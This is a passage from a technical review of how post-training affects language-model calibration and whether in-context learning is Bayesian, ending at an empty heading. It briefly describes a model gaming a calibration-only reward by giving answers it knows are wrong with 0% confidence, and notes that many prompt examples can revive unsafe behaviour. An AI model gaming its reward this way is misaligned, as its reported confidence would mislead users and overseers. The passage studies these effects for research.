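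The formula describes a training run that reaches its optimum, and real runs may stop well short of it. The formula also doesn't specify what people reward. In the example, the reward follows the chance of being right, but raters can't always check an answer. Leng and colleagues (2025), as cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Training on such a reward could make a model overconfident even where the sharpening in the example would be mild.

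### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining. If A is the answer in 60% of the sample replies to questions that the model can't tell apart, the average loss on those questions is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Giving it 92% would increase the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this difference on three models from one lineage:

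- Mistral-7B, a base model;
- a version of Zephyr, which other developers made from it by supervised fine-tuning;
- a further version, which those developers then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, but it is derived from the same optimum as above, so it should sharpen probabilities too. When the three models answered open questions in full sentences, the DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were better calibrated. This is the cleanest evidence that the type of training matters, because the models share a starting point, but it covers only one lineage of 7-billion-parameter models.

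Zhu and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in 2023. They compared several kinds of supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B, followed in one case by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning worsened calibration, but three epochs (passes through the data) of reinforcement learning added no significant calibration error on ordinary text, factual recall or exam questions.

Their supervised results suggest how training on log loss can harm calibration. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. It was smaller with conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project, even though Zhu and colleagues cut the two datasets to the same size. In almost all of the supervised runs, calibration got worse with more epochs. On the exam questions, one epoch of the OpenAssistant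 data improved calibration, but later epochs rapidly made it worse.

A model that sees a small dataset several times can become more certain of replies it has memorised, which lowers its training loss but not its loss on new text. Zhu and colleagues blame Alpaca's uniformity, since its replies cluster tightly in meaning and the volunteers' replies do not. Another possible reason is that a student model trained on a teacher's replies learns how often the teacher gives each answer. If the teacher always answers A where A is right only 60% of the time, the student will also become too certain of A, even if its training uses no reward.

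Training fewer parameters limited the harm. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, extra epochs often changed the calibration error by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which studied models that take images as well as text, found that accuracy and average confidence both rose after fine-tuning, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened.

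The reinforcement learning result is a weak test of the sharpening formula. Zhu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the model that three epochs of Alpaca training had already made overconfident, and they used LoRA, which limits changes in calibration even in supervised training. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of replies to general instructions. It may give nearly equal rewards to right and wrong letters on an exam question, and the formula gives no sharpening where the rewards are equal. A strong reward for correct answers could have affected the same model differently.

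The results conflict with the simpler claim that supervised fine-tuning is safe and reinforcement learning is harmful. Fine-tuning for several epochs on narrow or machine-written replies can damage calibration before reinforcement learning begins. The two experiments also used different measures. Nakkiran and colleagues counted sampled answers to open questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities. An experiment could show how much of the difference is real by applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately to the same well-calibrated base model, updating all its parameters and using both measures. The model pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested can't settle this, because they show only the start and end of post-training.

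### Scores that reward guessing

The way developers score models may add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p$ if it guesses and 0 if it abstains, so guessing scores higher on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

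The sharpening formula shows how strong this incentive could be if such a score served as the reward. Suppose that when a model knows nothing about a four-option question, it abstains 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. A guess scores 0.25 on average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of guessing rise from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{2.5} \approx 3$, so the model guesses about three times out of four.

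Kalai and colleagues suggest scoring confident errors below abstentions. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when $p - k(1-p) > 0$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure. In the example, the 1-point penalty would give a blind guess an average reward of −0.5, so the model would almost never guess.

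This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of calibration before and after training. Benchmark scores may affect only which version of a model a developer releases, without entering the reward directly. A model that guesses at every question can still be calibrated, so the incentive to guess better explains why models seldom admit ignorance than why their token probabilities are too high. Combined with sharpening, though, the incentive means that users can't recognize a guess from either the wording of a reply or its probability.

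### Answers presented as the model's own

A chat model also rates an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears in the model's own turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six post-trained models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the user's message or in the model's previous reply, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options. They measured confidence as the token probability of "true", as a stated percentage, and as a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which they converted to numbers.

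Average confidence was higher by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points, respectively, when the answer appeared as the model's own, and calibration error was higher by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points. The effect also appeared on school mathematics, questions about misconceptions and MMLU questions without options. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, confidence rose by 7.6 to 22.2 points. The effect varied widely between models. On stated percentages, the gap was 1.5 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35.4 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, with no consistent trend by model size.

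Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias, and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. This would be reasonable for an answer the model chose, since models tend to choose answers they rate as probable. But the researchers placed every option in the model's turn, including those it would have rejected. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should sum to 100%. Averaged over the models, they summed to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when presented as the user's, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The bias therefore makes an existing incoherence worse. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

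The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the position of the answer may not account for the whole gap. The bias also can't explain most of the miscalibration in the letter probabilities, since 13.1 of the 15.8 points remained without the chat format. The bias matters more when someone asks a chatbot how sure it is of what it has just said. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's before asking, which lowers overconfidence without retraining.

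### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for probabilities that are too sharp. A model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each possible token or option, and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. Neither changes the order of the options, so the top answer and its accuracy stay the same. Researchers choose $T$ by minimizing log loss on questions with known answers.

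In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested the calibration of one of their own language models after training it with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three sets of questions. Much of the information about uncertainty must therefore have survived the training in a compressed form. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

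The sharpening formula shows when this should happen. With two options, temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$, whereas the reward adds the difference in rewards divided by $\beta$. A single temperature can undo the reward exactly only if that difference is proportional to the original log odds. In the earlier example, where the reward follows the chance of being right and $\beta$ is 0.1, the temperature needed to restore the original belief depends on the belief:

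| Original belief | After training | Temperature that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 5.9 |
| 90% | 99.996% | 4.6 |
| 99% | 99.99994% | 3.1 |

A temperature of 5.9, fitted on the hard questions, would turn the justified 99% into 92%. A single temperature still corrects the probabilities fairly well here, because the reward is higher for the answer that was already more probable. If raters instead prefer a wrong but attractive answer, the ranking of the answers can change. If B earns 0.3 more reward than A in the 60/40 case, A's probability drops to 7%, and no temperature can make A the more probable answer again.

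In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a temperature fitted on one kind of data corrects calibration on another. They tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and medicine, with the temperature fitted either on other questions of the same kind or on Alpaca's general instructions. The figures are calibration errors in percentage points.

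| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 |

Adjusting each model by a single number, chosen using similar questions, removed between about half and seven-eighths of the error. Someone who has a model's record on such questions can therefore predict the direction of its errors and correct them, so none of the four models is epistemically efficient relative to that person. When the number was chosen using only Alpaca, the same method made two of the models worse.

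Xie, Chen and colleagues had offered an explanation in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024). Post-training miscalibrates different kinds of token by different amounts. The tokens that carry a fact or an answer make up a small part of ordinary text, so a temperature fitted on whole replies depends mostly on the other tokens. The team trained a small add-on that uses the model's internal state to set a separate temperature for each token. Like Jin and colleagues, they fitted it on general instructions and tested it on other tasks.

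For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the calibration error on MMLU was 29.8 points without correction, 27.0 with a single temperature and 12.5 with a separate temperature for each token. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding errors were 50.7, 49.2 and 19.7. Part of the per-token method's gain came from a training loss that pushes probabilities towards uniform wherever the model's top token is wrong. With other losses, the method's error on MMLU was 14.9 or 22.6 points. A single temperature sometimes did almost as well as the per-token method. On trivia questions, it cut the error of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 15.0 to 6.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the per-token method.

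## How well calibrated are today's deployed models, and can training restore calibration?

Deployed models still tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Where newer models have a lower calibration error, it is mostly because they get more answers right. In small experiments, training has produced much better calibration when the reward depended on the stated confidence as well as the answer.

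### Asking a model how sure it is

Temperature scaling needs a model's internal scores, which many commercial services hide, but anyone can ask a chatbot how confident it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the stated confidence is useful in five preference-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They compared it with the frequency of the most common answer in 10 samples, which they used in place of the hidden token probabilities. The table gives GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

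| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency over 10 samples | 7.8 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| Stated, with one answer | 2.4 | 20.1 | 35.0 |
| Stated, best of two candidate answers | 2.5 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| Stated, best of four candidate answers | 4.1 | 5.6 | 19.8 |

Asking the models to state their confidence cut calibration error by two-thirds on trivia but by less than a tenth on science. Tian and colleagues got larger gains on science by asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, and keeping the most probable one. With four candidates, the error fell by about three-quarters on science and by more than half on misconceptions. They took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they first consider how they might be wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering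 did not improve the calibration of their stated confidence.

Claude 1 was an exception, because its stated confidence in a single answer was worse calibrated than its sample frequencies on science (a calibration error of 26.5 points against 21.6) and slightly worse on misconceptions. GPT-4's stated confidence improved on its sample frequencies mostly in the level of confidence. On trivia and science, the two were about equally good at picking out the answers most likely to be right.

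### Successive models on Humanity's Last Exam

Developers rarely publish calibration results, so the best record across releases comes from an outside benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of very hard academic questions, now 2,500 in number, and asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. It measures calibration by the root-mean-square error,

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2},$$

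which uses bins like the ECE but gives large gaps more weight. At launch, every model did badly.

To separate calibration from accuracy, the table again divides each model's calibration error by its share of wrong answers. The results come from the August 2025 and February 2026 versions of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Developer | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Error ÷ share wrong |
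|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 0.72 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6% | 72 | 0.92 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 0.70 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 0.89 |

Calibration error fell by 22 points between the two Gemini models, but the ratio stayed the same, so higher accuracy explains the whole improvement. GPT-5 Pro's accuracy was 6 points higher than GPT-5's, but its calibration error was only 1 point lower, so its ratio was slightly higher.

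The wider field shows the same thing. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, the nine most accurate models had a median calibration error of 59 points. On its successor, run by Scale Labs, the median in November 2026 was 47 points for the nine most accurate models with a calibration figure. Over the same period, the median ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.84. But calibration varies a lot between models of equal accuracy. Two models on the later leaderboard each got about 46.5% right, with calibration errors of 20 and 51 points.

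Two features of the benchmark inflate these errors. First, its creators kept only questions that several then-leading models had failed, and even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. This selection effect should be weaker for later models, which makes the lack of progress more striking. Second, the answer key contains mistakes. According to the encyclopedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer when the key is wrong counts as overconfident. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which could account for some of the rise in the ratio.

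The exam's creators also treat high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, in which a model confidently invents false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

### Other tests of recent models

Results on easier questions are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. This 16-point gap is close to the 18 points it would have reached by stating 100% confidence on every answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary versions of the questions and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

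*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models with one human tester. The two best models and the human had Brier scores between 0.102 and 0.105, but five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. On mathematics, nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated. On questions whose answers they had no way of knowing, the models often stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, so models are not always overconfident.

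A model's confidence estimates can also be useful for ranking even when they are far too high. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis. On the 87 conjectures that were valid and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have had by saying 50% every time. But across all possible pairs of a conjecture it solved and one it failed to solve, the solved one had the higher estimate 71% of the time. It solved 2 of the 42 conjectures it gave 50–59%, and 3 of the 8 it gave 80–89%. Anyone who knew this record could have improved the forecasts by lowering all of them.

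### Forecasting questions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) put 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, to five models. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12 points and the other four had between 28 and 40, although all five had similar accuracy. Nel concluded that four of the models forecast worse than someone who always stated the base rate, and that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

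A problem with the prompt undermines much of this. It required each model to answer yes or no and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" with 80% confidence should therefore write 20. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once, so it apparently gave its confidence in its own answer. Nel's figures support this reading. When GPT-5.2 gave 90% or more, the event happened in only 34% of cases, but the model's yes-or-no answer was right in about 72%.

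Nel also reports each model's average confidence with numbers below 50% subtracted from 100%, so that 30% counts as 70%. This average is the same under both readings of the prompt, provided that the model's number reflects how strongly it believes its own answer. The last column below shows net overconfidence, which is this average minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE (points) | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) |
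|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 12.0 | 191 | 177 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 28.4 | 204 | 42 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 29.8 | 211 | 70 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 39.5 | 231 | 1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.7% | 29.7 | 228 | 117 | 16.0 |

All five models remain overconfident and Claude Opus 4.5 remains the best calibrated, but GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the net figure, so the true ECE may be higher than the value in the last column. The claim that four models do worse than the base rate should be retested with a clearer prompt. Nel tested only one model from each developer, so the results can't show whether calibration improves from one release to the next.

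### Reasoning models

Nel's claim about reasoning also lacks a control, because he did not test GPT-5.2 with less reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They paired each of six open reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with a version from the same family that does not reason at length. They used six datasets of 1,000 questions each. Two contained factual questions, where reasoning does little for accuracy, and four contained hard multiple-choice questions. Every model had to answer, assess its confidence step by step, and then choose one of ten ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

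In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. On trivia, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 4.2 points against 12.9 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, with nearly the same accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%). On a harder factual set, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (20.9 points against 24.6). Higher accuracy therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

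Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a comparison within a single model. Its reported ECE on trivia was 6.3 points with reasoning and 20.7 without. This comparison needs checking, because the results reported for Qwen3 with reasoning match those for another model, QwQ, in every figure, so one set is probably a copying error.

Yoon and colleagues attribute reasoning models' better calibration to the content of their reasoning. As these models worked through a question, their confidence became steadily better calibrated, whereas non-reasoning models showed no significant improvement. Removing the passages where a model explored alternatives or revised its reasoning made calibration worse. Non-reasoning models improved when given examples of such reasoning in the prompt, but telling a model to think about its own confidence helped only a little.

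Tian and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that producing several candidate answers helped and step-by-step reasoning did not. In both cases, calibration improved when the model considered other answers. Lacombe and colleagues may have found more overconfidence with larger reasoning budgets because the extra text mostly supported an answer the model had already reached, but nobody has tested this. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning models still had errors of 20 to 29 points on the harder factual set.

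### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the confidence a model states has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score from this reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

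$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is then

$$p - \bigl[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be right.

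The reward for correctness is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and earn the highest possible reward. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods which rewarded only calibration are open to this trick. Replacing the Brier score with log loss brings the problem back, because its penalty has no upper limit. The best expected reward becomes

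$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65. On hard questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0, would pay better than an honest attempt.

To test their reward, Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They ran a second experiment with mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy and then ECE in points. The "New tasks" figures are averages over six other datasets for the first experiment and five for the second.

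| Model | Two-paragraph questions | New tasks | Mathematics | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7%, 53 | 53.3%, 40 | 56.1%, 39 | 47.8%, 45 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0%, 37 | 53.9%, 46 | 72.9%, 26 | 52.5%, 49 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1%, 3 | 56.2%, 21 | 72.7%, 10 | 50.9%, 25 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers in every column, so the model must have claimed near-certainty almost every time. On the two-paragraph questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier term reduced the error on those questions to 3 points and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On new tasks, the error roughly halved but stayed high.

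Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its uncertainty that the trained model wrote before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues left the analysis out, the error on the two-paragraph questions rose only from 3 to 9 points. Adding the analysis to the model with the ordinary reward lowered its error only from 37 to 34 points.

Two things may explain why the ordinary-reward model was poorly calibrated even though Yoon and colleagues reported good results for reasoning models. The ordinary-reward model wrote only about 92 tokens per answer on the two-paragraph questions, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. Yoon and colleagues also compared their reasoning models with other post-trained models, not with base models.

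### Is the damage inherent?

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning need not leave a model's stated confidence poorly calibrated. Both versions started from the same base model, were trained this way on the same questions and reached similar accuracy on them, but only the version whose reward covered confidence became well calibrated. The base model's stated confidence was already off by 53 points, so training taught the model this skill rather than restoring it. Base models are often well calibrated when researchers instead measure confidence by how often a model repeats an answer across samples.

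Sharpening of a model's answer probabilities is harder to avoid, because any reward for right answers encourages it. Suppose the answer to a question has a 60% chance of being A and a 40% chance of being B, and the model always states the true probability of the answer it gives. Under the Brier reward, always answering A gives an average reward of 0.36, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives $0.6 \times 0.36 + 0.4 \times 0.16 = 0.28$. The best policy is therefore to answer A every time and state 60%. The stated confidence would be right, but an estimate of the model's confidence based on how often it answers A would be 100%.

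The method might not work as well in a deployed model, which must answer all kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues tested one small model, and its error of 21 to 25 points on new tasks shows that calibration learned in one domain carries over only partly. Training on more varied questions might fix this, but they did not test it.

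## Is learning from examples in the prompt a form of Bayesian inference?

Unlike training, examples in the prompt change a model's probabilities without changing its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was". Researchers call this in-context learning, and a popular explanation is that it is Bayesian inference, with pretraining supplying the prior and the examples serving as evidence. On simple tasks, models' predictions come close to those of Bayesian inference. But the predictions also depend on the order of the examples when order should make no difference, and there is little evidence that larger models are less sensitive to order in these cases.

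### Hidden topics

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the first to propose this explanation were Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that every training document has a hidden topic, $\theta$. The topic sets the rules of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. In short biographies, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the topic from the text so far. Its prediction is then an average over topics:

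$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

The first factor is the prediction for one topic, and the second is the posterior probability of that topic given the prompt. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves that no predictor has a lower expected log loss than this average on data with this structure, so pretraining pushes a model towards it.

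As the prompt gets longer, one topic comes to dominate. If $\theta^*$ is the topic behind the examples, the likelihood of a rival topic relative to it after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{p(\text{examples} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{examples} \mid \theta^*)} = e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)},$$

where $r_n$ is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n$ is about −0.5, ten examples shrink the rival's weight by a factor of about 150.

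A list of examples differs from ordinary text, however, since a biography wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still converges to the best one as examples are added, provided that each example gives more information about the topic than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the documents having hidden topics.

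### Coin flips

A biased coin is the simplest case, with the coin's chance of heads as the hidden topic. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + k$ and $\beta + n - k$, and the probability of heads on the next flip is

$$p(\text{heads}) = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

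The prior therefore works like $\alpha$ heads and $\beta$ tails that the forecaster has already counted. Suppose a coin lands on heads in 2 of 10 flips. A forecaster with a uniform prior ($\alpha = \beta = 1$) gives heads a probability of 3/12, or 25%. One who expected heads, with $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 3$, gives 9/20, or 45%. After 20 heads in 100 flips, the two forecasters give 21% and 25%. Both follow Bayes' rule throughout, and the evidence gradually outweighs the worse prior.

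Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, compared small open models with this formula. They used 50 wordings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Telling base models how often the coin lands on heads made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%. Showing them example flips worked better. Three flips improved the predictions markedly, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's actual probabilities.

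To follow the updating step by step, the researchers showed models 50 flips from a coin that favours heads three to one, followed by 50 from a coin that favours tails three to one. The models adapted to the change faster than the formula above, which weights all flips equally. A version that discounts old flips fitted better. Before each new flip it multiplies the running counts by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

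$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + h, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1-h),$$

where $h$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most of their error comes from poor priors.

This is generous for the models with short memories, whose updating is crude, though models with long memories update nearly correctly. With a constant discount, the combined weight of all past flips settles at $1/(1-\gamma)$. The best-fitting $\gamma$ for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.88, which amounts to a memory of about 8 flips. Post-trained Mistral 7B had the longest memory, about 11 flips, and post-trained Gemma 2 2B had the shortest, about one and a half. A Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also discount old flips, but would hardly ignore all but the last one or two during a run of 50 from the same coin.

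### The Bayesian scaling law

The same reasoning predicts how quickly a model should improve as the prompt gains examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a learner that is unsure which of several tasks it faces. In the simplest version, the probability it gives to the correct next example after $n$ examples is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

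- $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the prior probabilities of the right task and of the alternatives.
- $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the per-example probabilities, meaning how likely a correct example is under the right task and under the alternatives.
- $K$ is the learning efficiency. An example with $K = 2$ moves the posterior as far as two examples with $K = 1$.

Suppose the right task has a prior of only 1%, with $P^+ = 0.8$, $P^- = 0.2$ and $K = 1$. Each example multiplies the odds of the right task by four. The learner gives the correct example a probability of 21% at first, 44% after three examples and 75% after five, and then levels off near 80%. This S-shaped curve is typical when the prior is low.

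Arora and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 114 million parameters on the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and equal training compute. The two smallest did not learn from examples. For the others, the Bayesian law fitted the whole learning curve about as well as three ordinary curves with no Bayesian meaning, but it extrapolated better. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the best ordinary curve. The fitted priors were also roughly equal, which is correct because the five hidden processes behind the documents were equally common.

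Across seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say that a Bayesian account is compatible with the models' behavior, but don't claim to have proved it.

The law also suggests two ways post-training could reduce unwanted behaviour. It could remove the model's knowledge of how to produce the behaviour, which would lower $P^+$, or only make the behaviour less likely at the outset, which would lower $\rho^+$. In the small models, light supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, while direct preference optimisation also changed the per-example probabilities, even for the task it was supposed to favour. Arora and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviours, but many examples in the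 prompt could still bring them back. This would also happen with a Bayesian learner, because enough evidence outweighs any prior above zero. But they compared only one pair of models, and the "prior" is a parameter in a formula fitted to a curve that other formulas fit equally well.

### The martingale property

A stricter test is to look for a property that every Bayesian predictor must have. Flips of a single coin are exchangeable, which means that every reordering of a sequence is equally probable. Let $D$ be the flips so far, and $Z_{n+1}$ and $Z_{n+2}$ the next two. Before flip $n+1$ arrives, we can average the predictions that would follow each possible result:

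$$\sum_z p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid D)\; p(Z_{n+2} = y \mid D, z) = p(Z_{n+2} = y \mid D) = p(Z_{n+1} = y \mid D).$$

The first step uses the law of total probability. The second swaps the two flips, which exchangeability permits. The expected future prediction therefore equals the present one, which is the martingale property. With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 8/12, or 2/3. It rises to 9/13 if the next flip is heads and falls to 8/13 if it is tails, so its expected value is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{2}{3}$, the same as before.

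*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates why this matters with a drug trial that has results from 50 of its 100 patients. If the company uses a model to fill in the other 50, the generated results add no information, so on average they should not change the prediction for the next real patient. If they do, the model is in effect using its own output as evidence.

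The researchers gave six models a sequence of 50 coin flips, had them continue it, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference. Most models stayed within the range expected of the reference over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations became more frequent over 100 flips. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property on numbers from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated from the reference on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

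Long continuations are a harsh test because they give a model more chances to go astray. If the chance is 1% at each step, the model goes astray in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the short ones.

The first equality above holds for any model that samples from its own token probabilities, however bad they are, so a violation can only come from the second. It shows that the model does not treat the data as exchangeable. Order usually carries information in ordinary text, and a Bayesian whose prior came from such text might reasonably expect the odds to drift over a run of flips. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the examples in a prompt also depend on one another under the training distribution. Falck and colleagues are right that their results rule out exact Bayesian inference for exchangeable data, but the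 results leave open whether models average over hidden topics of some other kind.

### The cost of order

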